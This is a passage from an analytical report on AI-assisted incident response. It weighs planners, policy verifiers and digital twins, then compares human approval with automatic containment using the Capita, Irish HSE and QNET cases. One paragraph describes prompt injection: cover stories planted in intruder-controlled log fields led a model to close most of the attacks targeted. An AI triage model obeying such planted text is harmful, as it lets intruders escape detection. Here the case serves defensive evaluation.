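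This condition is very demanding. Suppose that every useful action saves at least one step and that recovery never takes more than ten steps, both in reality and in the model's estimate. Then η must be below 1 / (2 × 10 × 11), or about 0.0045, so the model could misplace only about a fifth of a percentage point of probability when it predicts what an action will do. The planner can still choose well when the condition fails, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

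The second result concerns the chance that all the candidates are hallucinated. The researchers check *L* sample actions by hand and measure the fraction that are hallucinated. The chance that the true rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most e^(−2ε²L). With 30 samples and 99% confidence, ε is about 0.28. If 3 of the 30 were hallucinated, the true rate could be as high as 38%, and the chance that three candidates are all hallucinated would be at most 0.38³, or about 5%.

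Multiplying the rates assumes that the candidates fail independently, which is doubtful when one model writes all three from the same logs. If the model mistakes the administrator's night work for an attack, all three candidates will probably target her. In the experiment, hallucinations fell roughly linearly as the researchers added candidates, while the bound falls exponentially. The researchers attribute the difference to running only three simulations per candidate, though shared mistakes would have a similar effect. They recommend that a person validate the actions in most cases.

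### When a model checks its own proposals

A deeper weakness of the planner is that the same model proposes an action and predicts its outcome. Suppose it proposes changing the administrator's password and predicts that this will evict the intruder. On many systems an open session survives a password change, so the intruder may stay connected. If the model lacks this fact when it writes the plan, it also lacks it in the simulation, and the action gets a good score because of the mistake. Choosing the lowest of several uncertain estimates makes this worse, because it favours actions the model is too optimistic about.

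The 2026 follow-up tries to detect such cases by looking for disagreement. The model predicts the number of remaining actions for each of three candidates, and the planner calculates

λ = exp(−0.9 × V)

where *V* is the variance, the average squared distance of the three predictions from their mean. If λ is 0.9 or less, the planner abstains and asks for outside feedback, either from an expert or from a test in a digital twin (a working replica of the affected system). Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 give a λ of about 0.55, so the planner would abstain. This is a strict setting. If the predictions are whole numbers, a single one that differs by one action is enough to stop the planner.

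Hammar and colleagues chose the threshold using 100 cases in which the planner would have picked a hallucinated action. The threshold should let through at most 5% of such cases if new incidents resemble the ones used to set it, which may not be true of a new kind of attack. In the tests, abstaining cut the share of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%, and the complete system needed 12.0 actions on average.

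Some of that improvement may come from the feedback, which explained to the model why an action would or would not work. A hospital would need a specialist or a replica to give the same feedback at two in the morning. The planner asked for feedback an average of 2.24 times, and about half of the requests were unnecessary. Disagreement among candidates is also an imperfect sign of error, because one good candidate will disagree with two poor ones, and three that share a false assumption about passwords may agree perfectly.

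### Running the commands

Running the commands in a replica gives better evidence than the model's prediction, because it shows whether they work. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) built a replica with five servers and attacked it in three ways, taking over three, four or all five servers. Their planner chooses which server to repair next by simulating how the attack could spread. The model then proposes commands for that server, and the planner tries them in the replica and rules out any that do not run. The planner uses the observed result to plan the next step.

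The researchers ran each method 50 times per attack and counted how often it fully restored the network. Their planner succeeded in about 90% of runs. General-purpose models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75%. The 2025 planner and another earlier system, IRCopilot, succeeded in 50% to 65%.

When tested on written plans, the 2025 planner had failed in only 3% of recoveries. The two figures come from different incidents and different scoring, so the difference can't be attributed to a single cause. Still, a reader can give full marks to a written instruction such as "revoke the attacker's access", while a running server needs the exact command, with the right account name, on the right machine. The planner had also beaten general-purpose models in the written test, but it had no clear lead over them on running servers, although the models tested there were a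 year newer.

The 90% figure has its own limits. Gao and colleagues scored the plans in the same replica that their planner had used to test its commands, so the experiment cannot show how the replica differs from a real network. Their recovery times exclude planning, running the model and testing in the replica, and the hospital would have to wait for all three. A replica of the hospital's file server would show whether the server restarts, but not how the plan affects nurses who need a patient's documents.

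### Ranking actions by business impact

AgentSOC, a design from April 2026, puts the cost to the organisation into the choice itself. In the version that Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, describe, a language model proposes several explanations for an alert. A second component checks each one against a graph of machines and access rights, similar to the entity graph, and discards those that the network would not allow. The software then scores the possible actions:

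score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Both inputs run from 0 to 1, and an organisation can change the two weights. Roy and Singh say that the ranking combines technical urgency with business constraints, but the formula has no term for time. Urgency enters only through how well an action would contain the attack. Their example is a finance employee's stolen account, which someone has used to reach a database server:

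| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

The ranking depends on who supplies the impact figures and how current they are. Suppose the hospital uses the same scores for its laptop and its administrator's account, and that disconnecting the file server has a containment value of 0.95. If the inventory reflects how much the wards depend on the server, its impact is 1 and disconnecting it scores 0.365, well below the scores of the other two containment actions. If the inventory still lists the server as storage for letters and rotas, the impact might be 0.2, which raises the score to 0.605 and makes disconnecting it the first choice. AgentSOC sends high-impact plans to an analyst and lets low-impact ones run, so the outdated entry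 would also mean that the plan runs without review by an analyst who might have noticed the error.

The proof of concept doesn't show whether the ranking is good. It follows a single incident, based on a sample of 5,000 events from the Los Alamos logon records, through an invented network of 50 nodes. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and the whole process took about half a second. The actions were only rehearsed, so nobody isolated a machine or observed the effects. Roy and Singh acknowledge that the impact scores are simplified estimates. They also claim more consistent sorting of alerts, but they didn't measure how analysts or a competing tool performed.

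### Wrong diagnoses and wrong orders

All of these planners depend on a correct account of what happened. Gao and colleagues tested how well their fine-tuned model identifies an attacker's methods from logs, and it did poorly on the two that matter most at the hospital. It missed 35% of the cases that involved stolen login details, and only 53% of its reports that an attacker had moved from one machine to another were correct. To reduce such errors, their planner runs the model ten times and keeps the methods that appear in more than half of the answers. This removes occasional mistakes but not consistent ones, and the researchers list wrong diagnosis as a limitation of their method.

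The model's estimates of which machines the attacker had reached were also uncertain. In the attack that took over three servers, it gave each of the other two only a 58% chance of being safe. A plan based on that estimate could rebuild a healthy server and interrupt its users unnecessarily.

Checks on a diagnosis can fail too. In AgentSOC's example, the software considered a harmless explanation, a misconfiguration, but rejected it because its records showed no service or task connected with that user. This may have been correct. But if the hospital's administrator had agreed by telephone to install an urgent update that night, the records would also have shown nothing, and the software would have rejected the true explanation.

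A plan can also put its steps in the wrong order, and counting actions is a poor way to detect this. Isolating the laptop before disabling the administrator's account warns the intruder too early, but both orders contain two actions, so the 2025 planner would distinguish them only if the model predicted the intruder's reaction.

That planner can also lose evidence the way the hospital's draft plan does. It keeps one "evidence preserved" entry for the whole incident, so copying the laptop could turn the entry to "yes" before anyone has copied the file server. Restoring the server would then look like the natural next step. Gao and colleagues give each machine its own six entries, which makes the missing copy visible, but a model still fills them in and can get them wrong. A fixed rule that blocks restoring any machine until it has been copied would not depend on the model's judgement.

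## What can software check in a plan before a person sees it?

A policy verifier is a fixed program that checks whether a proposed plan follows the organisation's written rules, such as "copy a machine before restoring it". Software can also test whether the plan works by rehearsing it on a copy of the network and recording what happens. Both checks can run without a person, even at night, so they could catch some bad plans before the hospital's analyst spends time on them.

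### Three kinds of rule

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for response plans that language models write. The model receives the details of an incident and a catalogue of five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host (any computer on the network), reset administrators' passwords, block traffic to an outside address, and restore a host. It returns a list of actions from this catalogue, and the verifier checks the list against four rules of three kinds.

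| Kind of rule | The rule in SOCpilot | If the plan breaks it, the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| An action must be present | Isolate the host if the logs show a reverse shell, a connection that gives an intruder a command line on the machine | adds the action |
| An action must come first | Collect forensic evidence before restoring a host | inserts the evidence step |
| An action needs approval | Isolate or restore a host only with recorded approval (two rules) | removes the action, or holds it for a person |

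Suppose a model proposes a plan with one step, "restore host". The verifier finds no evidence collection before the restoration, so it inserts "collect forensics". It then removes "restore host" because it finds no recorded approval for that step. The final plan is "collect forensics", with a record of both changes and the rules behind them.

Barbieri and colleagues considered using a second language model as the judge but chose a fixed program because it always gives the same verdict on the same plan and leaves a record that an auditor can check. A fixed program is also faster. In *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on AI agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings, a model-based checker made simulations take 74% longer on average, while a fixed check took microseconds.

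These rules are too coarse for the hospital's draft plan because the verifier reads a list of action names for the whole incident, without checking which machine each action affects. Like the 2025 planner, it would accept a copy of the laptop as enough evidence to restore the file server. It would also treat isolating the clerk's laptop and disconnecting the ward documents as the same action, "isolate host".

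The rules can also conflict. The verifier checks for missing actions first and for approvals last. If the logs showed a reverse shell, the verifier would apparently add the isolation that one rule requires and then remove it because nobody had approved it.

### Rules in the prompt

A simpler approach is to give the model the rules and rely on it to follow them. Barbieri and colleagues tested this on 200 real, closed incidents from the SOC of one financial-sector organisation. They chose the incidents for variety, so the sample doesn't show how often each type occurs. Two models each wrote two plans per incident, one with the rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans.

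| Model | Rules in the prompt? | Plans that broke a rule | Restorations removed | Isolations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 89 | 9 |

The rules helped GPT-5.2 slightly and made Claude much worse. Claude did worse almost entirely because it proposed far more restorations after being told that they needed approval. The researchers don't identify the cause, but the extra text may have drawn the model's attention to restoring hosts.

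The word "violation" also makes these plans sound more dangerous than they were. An analyst was supposed to review each plan before anything ran, so a model might reasonably propose a restoration for approval. But the model could return only a list of action names, apparently with no way to mark one as awaiting approval, so it could comply only by leaving the restoration out. The 87% therefore measures how often Claude suggested an action that needed approval. No unauthorised restoration would have run unless the analyst had let it through.

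In other settings, rules in the prompt work much better. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent that acts through software tools. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out forbidden actions in over 98% of the threat cases. With the policy, it did so in 13% to 15%, and a separately trained guard model reduced this to about 8%. That is still too high for a hospital to rely on to protect its ward documents.

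### Did the verifier remove useful work?

Across the 800 plans, the verifier removed 466 actions: 431 restorations and 35 isolations. Barbieri and colleagues report that this did not reduce "task coverage", the share of the analysts' own actions that also appear in the model's plan. That result doesn't show that a hospital could let a verifier delete actions without worrying about losing good ones, although it seems to.

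But the measure could hardly have fallen. To find out what the analysts did, the researchers matched the tasks in each case record by keyword to the five catalogue actions. None of the matched tasks was a restoration, so deleting a restoration could not remove anything the analysts had done, whether or not the machine needed restoring.

The isolations have a similar problem. The researchers had no approval logs, so they inferred approval from the same matching of tasks to actions. In effect, an isolation counted as approved if the analysts had isolated a host in that incident. They had done so in 191 of the 200 incidents, so an isolation would break the rule only in the other nine. The verifier deleted 8, 9, 9 and 9 isolations from the four sets of plans, as this reading predicts. It deleted isolations only where the analysts had isolated nothing, so these deletions could not lower coverage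 either.

The models proposed 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the analysts had not carried out, and the verifier removed exactly that many of each. The paper reports that the plans became more similar to the analysts' work after verification, but this was guaranteed because the verifier deleted only actions that the analysts had not taken.

The analysts' record of zero violations in 200 incidents needs the same caution, because they would have scored zero however closely they followed the organisation's policy. Their records contain no restorations, their isolations count as approved, and no incident contained the reverse shell that would trigger the remaining rule. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that the approval evidence is a substitute for real logs and that only the approval rules were triggered. No model put a restoration before evidence collection, so the verifier never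 had to make the insertion shown in the worked example.

In a separate check, the researchers ran 18 candidate rules on the same incidents, and 17 took effect. This shows that the program can add and reorder actions, but not how often models write plans that need such changes.

The present results show that a fixed program can apply approval rules consistently, but not that the actions it deletes are worthless. A better test would have experienced responders judge whether each action was needed, without knowing which ones the verifier removed.

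### Removing an action or holding it

The verifier can also hold an unapproved action for a person instead of deleting it, which is closer to prior approval. When the researchers recalculated their results with all 466 actions held, coverage stayed the same. For Claude with the rules in its prompt, the analysts had also taken 67% of the proposed actions, compared with 93% after deletion. The figure is lower only because this measure counts every extra proposal as an error, including the held ones.

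If nobody at the hospital has approved anything, deletion removes the isolation of the laptop, the disconnection of the file server and the restoration. The analyst would receive a plan that copies evidence and perhaps resets a password, while the intruder stays connected. She might notice what is missing if she reads the record of changes. If the software instead holds the three actions for her approval, she has to make three decisions, which takes longer but does not depend on her noticing a gap.

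### Who checks the rules?

Someone has to write the rules and keep them current. *NOMOS* points out that hand-written checks move the bottleneck from the model to that person. Its system uses a language model to extract rules from a written policy and does the rest of the translation with fixed programs.

Translating policies and playbooks into machine-readable form can introduce errors. *interwhen* (2026) describes a method that turns a written policy into a formal specification, then proves that the checking program matches the specification. A person must still confirm that the specification matches the original policy and that the rules don't contradict each other. *From Legacy to Standard* (2025) uses language models to convert playbooks into a standard machine-readable format. Its checker confirms that the format is valid, but not that the new playbook does the same thing as the old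 one.

A verifier also depends on the same inventory that the planners use. If the hospital's list of clinical systems omits the file server, the verifier will apply its rule correctly and still fail to protect the wards.

### Rehearsing the plan on a copy

A verifier checks the plan without running it, so it cannot detect a command that names the wrong disk, but a rehearsal in a digital twin can. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes building a twin by reproducing the relevant machines and connections, adding programs that play the attackers, defenders and ordinary users, and installing monitoring. For cloud systems, Gao and colleagues, whose five-server replica appeared in the previous section, suggest taking snapshots and starting them in a separate private cloud.

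A digital twin can also test the diagnosis. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) replayed a model's guess at the attack sequence in a twin with about 33 components. If the replay produced different alerts or affected different machines from the real incident, the model received the differences and revised its guess once.

Replay helped most with one step in which the attacker gained higher privileges on a machine. The model identified that step in 15% of attempts before replay and 65% after it. The model already identified every step of the most advanced attack without replay. Averaged over all steps, replay raised the rate from 76% to 87% for the intermediate attack and from 50% to 60% for the simplest, where the model still missed 40% of steps on average.

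The planner then rehearsed its recovery commands in the copy, as in the five-server study.

| Attack | Recovered, with rehearsal | Best general-purpose model | Planning and rehearsal | Running the chosen commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 138 seconds |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 144 seconds |

These success rates again come from the copy used for rehearsal, so they may not carry over to a real network. The planner also used specially trained models, so rehearsal may not explain the whole difference.

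The planning times are more useful to the hospital. A 90-minute rehearsal is too slow for isolating a laptop while an intruder moves through the network, but it is short compared with a recovery that lasts days. The hospital could contain the attack first, then rehearse restoring the file server while the team copies the evidence. The rehearsal would not delay recovery, because the restoration cannot start until the copying ends.

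For industrial equipment, the copy has to include the physical process. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes using a digital twin of an industrial plant to certify that an automatic countermeasure is safe before it reaches the equipment, and notes that existing twins are mostly used for monitoring and diagnosis. A hospital would want this check for its ventilation, where blocking a suspicious command might also block a legitimate change in air pressure.

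### What the copy leaves out

Most copies of a network have no real users. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists about the simulated networks that researchers use to train automatic defenders. They warn that without simulated users, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that severely disrupt normal work. A defence that beats a predictable simulated attacker may also fail against a real one. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains its defender on a more realistic "operational network", which runs real software but still has no real users or attackers.

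In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured how much the users matter. They trained defenders in a simple simulator, then tested them on 37 virtual machines under automated attack in 134 two-hour episodes. A defender could switch a machine off or cut its traffic to other parts of the network. It accumulated a penalty for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine it made unavailable itself. The table gives the average penalty against an attacker that headed straight for the payroll server.

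| Defender | No simulated users | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Trained with some false alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| Acts on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Trained without false alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Three human operators | not tested | 2,956 |

In the network without users, the best automatic defender cost only 11% more than doing nothing. With users present, it cost twice as much, mainly because ordinary work set off false alerts and the defender shut down healthy machines. A rehearsal in a copy without users would have missed most of that harm.

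The human operators avoided most of these mistakes, although doing nothing still had a slightly lower cost against this attacker. Against an attacker that explored more widely, two other operators averaged a cost of 2,875, compared with 8,597 for the best automatic defender and 10,875 for doing nothing. Five people are too few to draw a firm conclusion about human skill, but the users clearly affected the software.

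The researchers also describe problems that a hospital would want to find in a copy first. Their first version of isolation stopped a machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. Deleting a compromised administrator account broke the machine. Some commands failed silently because a queue was full, and the defender assumed they had worked. The simulated users switched machines back on after the defender shut them down, and the researchers eventually removed that ability. A nurse who finds a ward computer switched off would probably do the same.

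A copy can also make a plan look better than it is. For several rounds, a fault stopped the automated attacker from working properly, and the researchers credited the defenders with blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. The hospital should likewise run the attack once in its copy without the plan, to confirm that the attack works there.

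Little research compares a simulator's predictions with what happens on a more realistic network. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator Nyberg and colleagues used for training, makes only a limited comparison and notes that there is little precedent for such comparisons.

### What remains for the approver

Both checks can pass a plan that is wrong for the incident. The table shows how they handle possible faults in the hospital's plan, assuming a verifier that tracks each machine and a twin that runs the hospital's real software.

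| Fault in the plan | Would a verifier catch it? | Would a rehearsal catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| It restores the server before anyone has copied it | Yes, with a rule for each machine | Probably not, because the restoration works |
| The restore command names the wrong disk | No | Yes |
| The intruder stays logged in after a password change | Only if a rule requires ending open sessions | Yes, if the copy includes the intruder's session |
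| Wards lose their documents | Only if the list of clinical systems includes the server | Only if the copy includes ward staff at work |
| The "intruder" is the administrator doing maintenance | No | Probably not, because the replay may match the logs |

The last fault is the hardest for software to detect, because the logs do not show that someone agreed to the maintenance by telephone. The plan could comply with every rule and run perfectly in the copy, and still lock out the administrator the hospital needs. The analyst can check by calling the administrator on a known number, which takes a few minutes.

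A plan can also leave out a step that no rule requires. In SOCpilot's records, analysts reset administrators' passwords in 191 of the 200 incidents. The models wrote four plans for each of those 191 incidents, and 515 of the 764 plans (67%) left out the reset. The verifier didn't add it to any of them, because its rules don't mention passwords. At the hospital, such a plan could isolate the laptop with full approval and leave the intruder with a working administrator's password.

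## What does waiting for approval cost, and what does acting without it cost?

Suppose the hospital's draft plan has passed every software check and is waiting on the analyst's screen. The intruder can keep working while she reads it. If the software acts without her, the intruder doesn't get that extra time, but the software may disable an innocent administrator's account. Which is worse depends on how fast intruders move, how fast people answer and how often the software is wrong.

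### How fast intruders move

Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly figures from their own cases. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents, and KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives that report's figure for how soon the fastest intruders steal data. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives Mandiant's figure for how quickly one criminal group passes its access to another.

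| What the clock measures | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to the next system, criminal groups | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | About 48 minutes (implied by a 65% rise in speed) | CrowdStrike |
| First access to data theft, fastest quarter of intrusions | 72 minutes | 285 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| First access to handover to a second group, median | 22 seconds | Over 8 hours in 2022 | Mandiant |
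| Time an intruder stays undetected, median | 14 days | 11 days | Mandiant |

The 22 seconds are the time before a second group receives the access, not the time an intruder needs to spread. This matters for an alert that looks minor. In 2022, a SOC that found a small infection in the morning often had until the evening before anyone else could use it, but SOCs no longer have that time.

The last row moves in the opposite direction, a rise that Google Cloud (2026) attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean operatives who take IT jobs under false pretences. The median stay for each of those groups was 122 days, so ten minutes of review would add almost nothing.

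The fast figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. CrowdStrike's average breakout time covers only intruders who spread, so it leaves out those whom defenders stopped on the first machine. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell products that promise a faster response. Still, if a criminal moving at the average speed breaks into the clerk's laptop at 2:00 and the alert appears at once, the intruder reaches a second machine at about 2:29. An approver who takes an hour to answer would be too late to prevent that, though five minutes would be soon enough. In the 27-second case, no approver could answer in time.

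### How long people take

Figures for how long a SOC takes to get from an alert to containment are harder to find. Figures for how long an intruder stays undetected can't replace them, because that period ends when somebody notices the attack. Official investigations do give exact times for single incidents. One of the best documented is the 2023 attack on Capita, a British company that runs pension schemes and other services for clients. The times below come from the *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*, published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

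| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's device downloads a malicious file |
| 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| About 08:50 | A second alert tells the SOC that it has missed its deadline |
| 12:21 | The intruder logs on with a powerful administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the device |
| 29 to 30 March | The intruder copies nearly a terabyte of data |
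| 31 March | The intruder runs ransomware and resets passwords on 59,359 accounts |

Capita's target for responding to such an alert was one hour. Meeting it would have cut off the device more than three hours before the administrator logon. Capita took 58 hours, and by then isolating the device achieved little because the intruder had the other account. The harm from waiting therefore rose suddenly rather than steadily, when the intruder gained an account that worked elsewhere, at some point before 12:21.

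The intruder stole personal information about 6.6 million people, and the regulator fined Capita £14 million, partly because of the delay. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita had also left its administrator accounts poorly separated, although testers and others had flagged the weakness at least three times.

The SOC was understaffed and had missed its response targets for at least six months, and nobody dealt with the alert. Some automatic action ran at once, but isolating the device was left to people. No approval step held up the quarantine, but a request for prior approval would presumably have sat in the same queue as the alert. With a veto window, the software would have isolated the device when nobody objected.

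The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), involved a different kind of delay. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found that antivirus software had detected two tools common among ransomware groups on the first infected computer on 31 March. The software was in monitor mode, so it reported the tools without blocking them. Investigators found no significant activity by the attacker from then until 7 May, so an approver could have taken a month to agree to isolate that computer and still have been in time.

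By 13 May, people were responding, but badly. The HSE's antivirus supplier warned of unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart servers. Staff also followed up a hospital's report of suspicious traffic and concluded that the traffic came from the hospital, when it came from the HSE. The ransomware ran at about 1 a.m. the next day.

Both cases are evidence against a design in which nothing happens until an overstretched team notices, but neither is good evidence against a ten-minute approval step with an alert analyst on duty. The hospital should therefore measure how long its night shift takes to answer, because reading a plan may be a small part of the delay.

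### 128 seconds at QNET

In August 2026, Microsoft published a case in which its software isolated a device without human approval. The customer was QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker.

| Time | Event | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 to 09:22 | The user opens the file and the Windows program contacts the attacker | |
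| 09:23:20 | The fetched code runs, and two detection engines flag it | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | The software chooses to isolate the device | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The device is off the network | 128 |

The software took 102 of the 128 seconds to choose a response. An approver would then have started her review at 09:25:02. If she had taken five minutes, the device would have been off the network at about 09:30, seven minutes after detection.

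Microsoft suggests that waiting for human approval could have given the attacker time to steal passwords and secure lasting access. This is plausible, but nobody observed it. There was no comparison device where the response to the same attack waited for human approval, and the attacker's plans for the next five minutes are unknown. Microsoft also saw no attempt to reach other machines before the device was isolated, so the case does not show that the software stopped an attack that was already spreading.

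The time before detection may matter more than the time spent waiting for approval. If the activity began at 08:30, the attacker had 53 minutes on the device before any alarm, which is longer than the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports. Detecting the file when the user opened it could have saved far more time than removing a five-minute approval. But Microsoft's account is unclear about when the user opened the file. Microsoft puts it before 09:22 in its timeline but at about 09:23:20 in its list of the attacker's techniques. If the later time is right, almost no time passed before detection.

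QNET's experience shows that automatic isolation can work in about two minutes on a real company's device. But it is a single success that the vendor chose to publish, so it cannot show how often the software isolates the wrong device.

### What 99% precision means

For that question, Microsoft offers a percentage. Its software isolates a device only when it reaches a verdict of high confidence, a threshold that Microsoft says it maintains at 99% precision. Precision is the share of actions that hit real attacks:

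precision = correct containments / all containments

At 99% precision, about 10 of every 1,000 containments are wrongful. Precision doesn't count missed attacks, so a system that contained one obvious attack a year and missed the rest could still score 100%.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the figure is 99% or higher and comes from real customers' systems. Microsoft decides which detections were correct by combining the output of its models, links between its products and the judgement of its experts. Results from real systems are more informative than a laboratory test, but Microsoft is assessing its own product, partly with its own software.

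A single hospital could also see lower precision than Microsoft's customers do overall. Suppose that, across all customers, a detector acts on 99 real attacks for every harmless event. At a hospital with the same amount of confusing but harmless activity and only a tenth as many attacks, the same detector would act on 9.9 real attacks for every harmless event. Its precision there would be 9.9 / 10.9, or 91%, so about 9% of containments would be wrongful, compared with 1% across all customers.

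Precision also weights every mistake equally. Ten wrongful containments might stop ten clerks from working for an hour, or nine clerks and the only administrator on duty. Automatic device isolation currently covers workstations, so QNET's 128 seconds are relevant to isolating a clerk's laptop but much less relevant to disconnecting the file server.

Microsoft tries to make mistakes both rarer and less harmful. It first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they only record what they would have done. Isolation ends after a set time, and staff can lift it earlier. A customer can also exempt particular accounts and devices, although Microsoft advises against exemptions. One milder action, "contain user", blocks a suspicious account on protected devices without disabling it, which might let some of the hospital's automatic jobs keep running.

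The time limit carries a risk of its own. If nobody investigates before it expires, a real intruder gets the connection back.

### What containment can do to a hospital

Well-documented cases of serious harm from automatic containment are harder to find than cases of harm from delay, but such harm isn't necessarily rare. A data theft can lead to a regulator's investigation with a public timeline, while a company that wrongly isolates an engineer can reconnect her and tell nobody. Microsoft's figure implies that wrongful containments happen.

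The best evidence of how much harm a large containment can do comes from one that people ordered in Ireland. Hospitals began to report encrypted systems at 02:50 on 14 May 2021. On a call at 05:10, the HSE's specialists decided to cut all connections to the national health network, and by 10:00 the HSE was switching off all its systems. PwC found that this removed the attacker's access. Staff across the country also lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones.

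The ransomware caused much of the damage that followed, so the shutdown wasn't responsible for all of it. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, makes it possible to partly separate the effects of the two. In one group of hospitals, the attack left local systems mostly unaffected, and the main problems came from losing access to national systems that the HSE had switched off. With the national archive of X-rays and scans offline, doctors could take new images but could not see old ones or share them with other hospitals.

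In this case the attack was real and the shutdown was probably justified. But disconnecting a server harms patients just as much when there is no intruder on it.

Two other organisations show how much smaller an early containment can be. On 12 May, a hospital that PwC calls Hospital A reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The next day, Ireland's Department of Health installed new protection on most of its systems. Both prevented widespread encryption, though the Department still had to shut down some services and went without normal email for several days. The HSE acted after the ransomware had run, when the containment available to it was a national shutdown. An estimate of the harm from waiting should include the possibility that a late containment may have to be much larger than an early one.

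### One simulation of both policies

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the simulation study that also tested entity graphs, directly compares human and automatic containment. Canale used a two-day run with 73 attacks, 39 of which the detection steps had found. Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert after a delay typical of working hours. Under the second, a language model judged each alert. If the model called it malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, the software immediately isolated the person or device. If the model called it benign, the software closed the alert. All other alerts went to a person. A stricter version required a confidence of 0.95 for isolation.

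| Result | Person reviews every alert | Automatic, 0.8 | Automatic, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 | not reported |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | not reported |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 | not reported |
| Automatic containments per day | none | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful ones among them | none | 2 | 1.3 |

When approval was removed, containment was three times as fast, but the number of contained attacks fell by almost half. We can't attribute these differences to approval alone, because the automatic policy both isolated suspects and closed alerts without approval. An attack whose alerts have all been closed never reaches containment, however fast the software is.

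The two medians also can't be compared fairly, because they cover different attacks. The 8.9-minute median covers only the 17 attacks that the automatic policy contained, since the attacks it failed to contain have no containment time. If those 17 were the obvious ones, a person might also have contained them faster than average.

The software saved analysts' time mostly by closing alerts, and only a small part of the saving came from containing attacks. People reviewed 76 alerts a day under the first policy. Under the second, the software acted on about 16 and passed 6 to people, so it must have closed about 54. A hospital could keep the fast isolation and send the other 60 alerts a day to people. If the same staff reviewed those alerts as quickly, this policy should contain at least as many attacks as full human review, but Canale did not test it.

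Attackers can also try to trigger automatic closing. In a separate experiment, Canale let an attacking model add text to fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's name, and try again after each failure. Within eight attempts, it got the smaller of two Gemini models to close 56% of the 27 attacks it targeted. The text that worked contained a cover story, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging session.

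There were so few wrongful containments that the policies should be compared cautiously. If Canale counted them over the same day and a half as the other triage results, the automatic policy made about three and the strict one about two, a difference of about one engineer. Canale reports no mistakes for the human policy, and the description of the simulation mentions only how long reviewers take, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would isolate fewer innocent users.

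Canale concludes that automatic response suits a narrow set of high-confidence actions with limited side effects. The results are consistent with that advice but don't establish which actions belong in that set.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the damage if the software cuts off an innocent user or system, and *W* the extra loss if a real intruder keeps working while the organisation waits for the reviewer's answer. Assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

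If the software acts at once, it does damage only when there is no attack, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × D. If it waits, the reviewer rejects every wrongful containment, and the only loss comes from real attacks that continue in the meantime. That expected loss is p × W. Acting at once is better when

(1 − p) × D < p × W

which is the same as

p > D / (D + W)

Containing a real attack can also do harm, as it did in Ireland. The formula leaves this harm out because the organisation suffers it either way, since the reviewer would approve the same action a little later. If she would choose a gentler action instead, such as blocking one account's access to the file server, waiting is worth more than the formula implies.

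Suppose that the hospital expects a 30-minute wait and that the probability of an attack is 60%. All the amounts are invented.

| | Isolate the clerk's laptop | Disconnect the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if wrongful (D) | £300 | £80,000 |
| Loss from waiting (W) | £9,700 | £20,000 |
| Break-even probability | 300 / 10,000 = 3% | 80,000 / 100,000 = 80% |
| Expected loss if the software acts at once | 0.4 × 300 = £120 | 0.4 × 80,000 = £32,000 |
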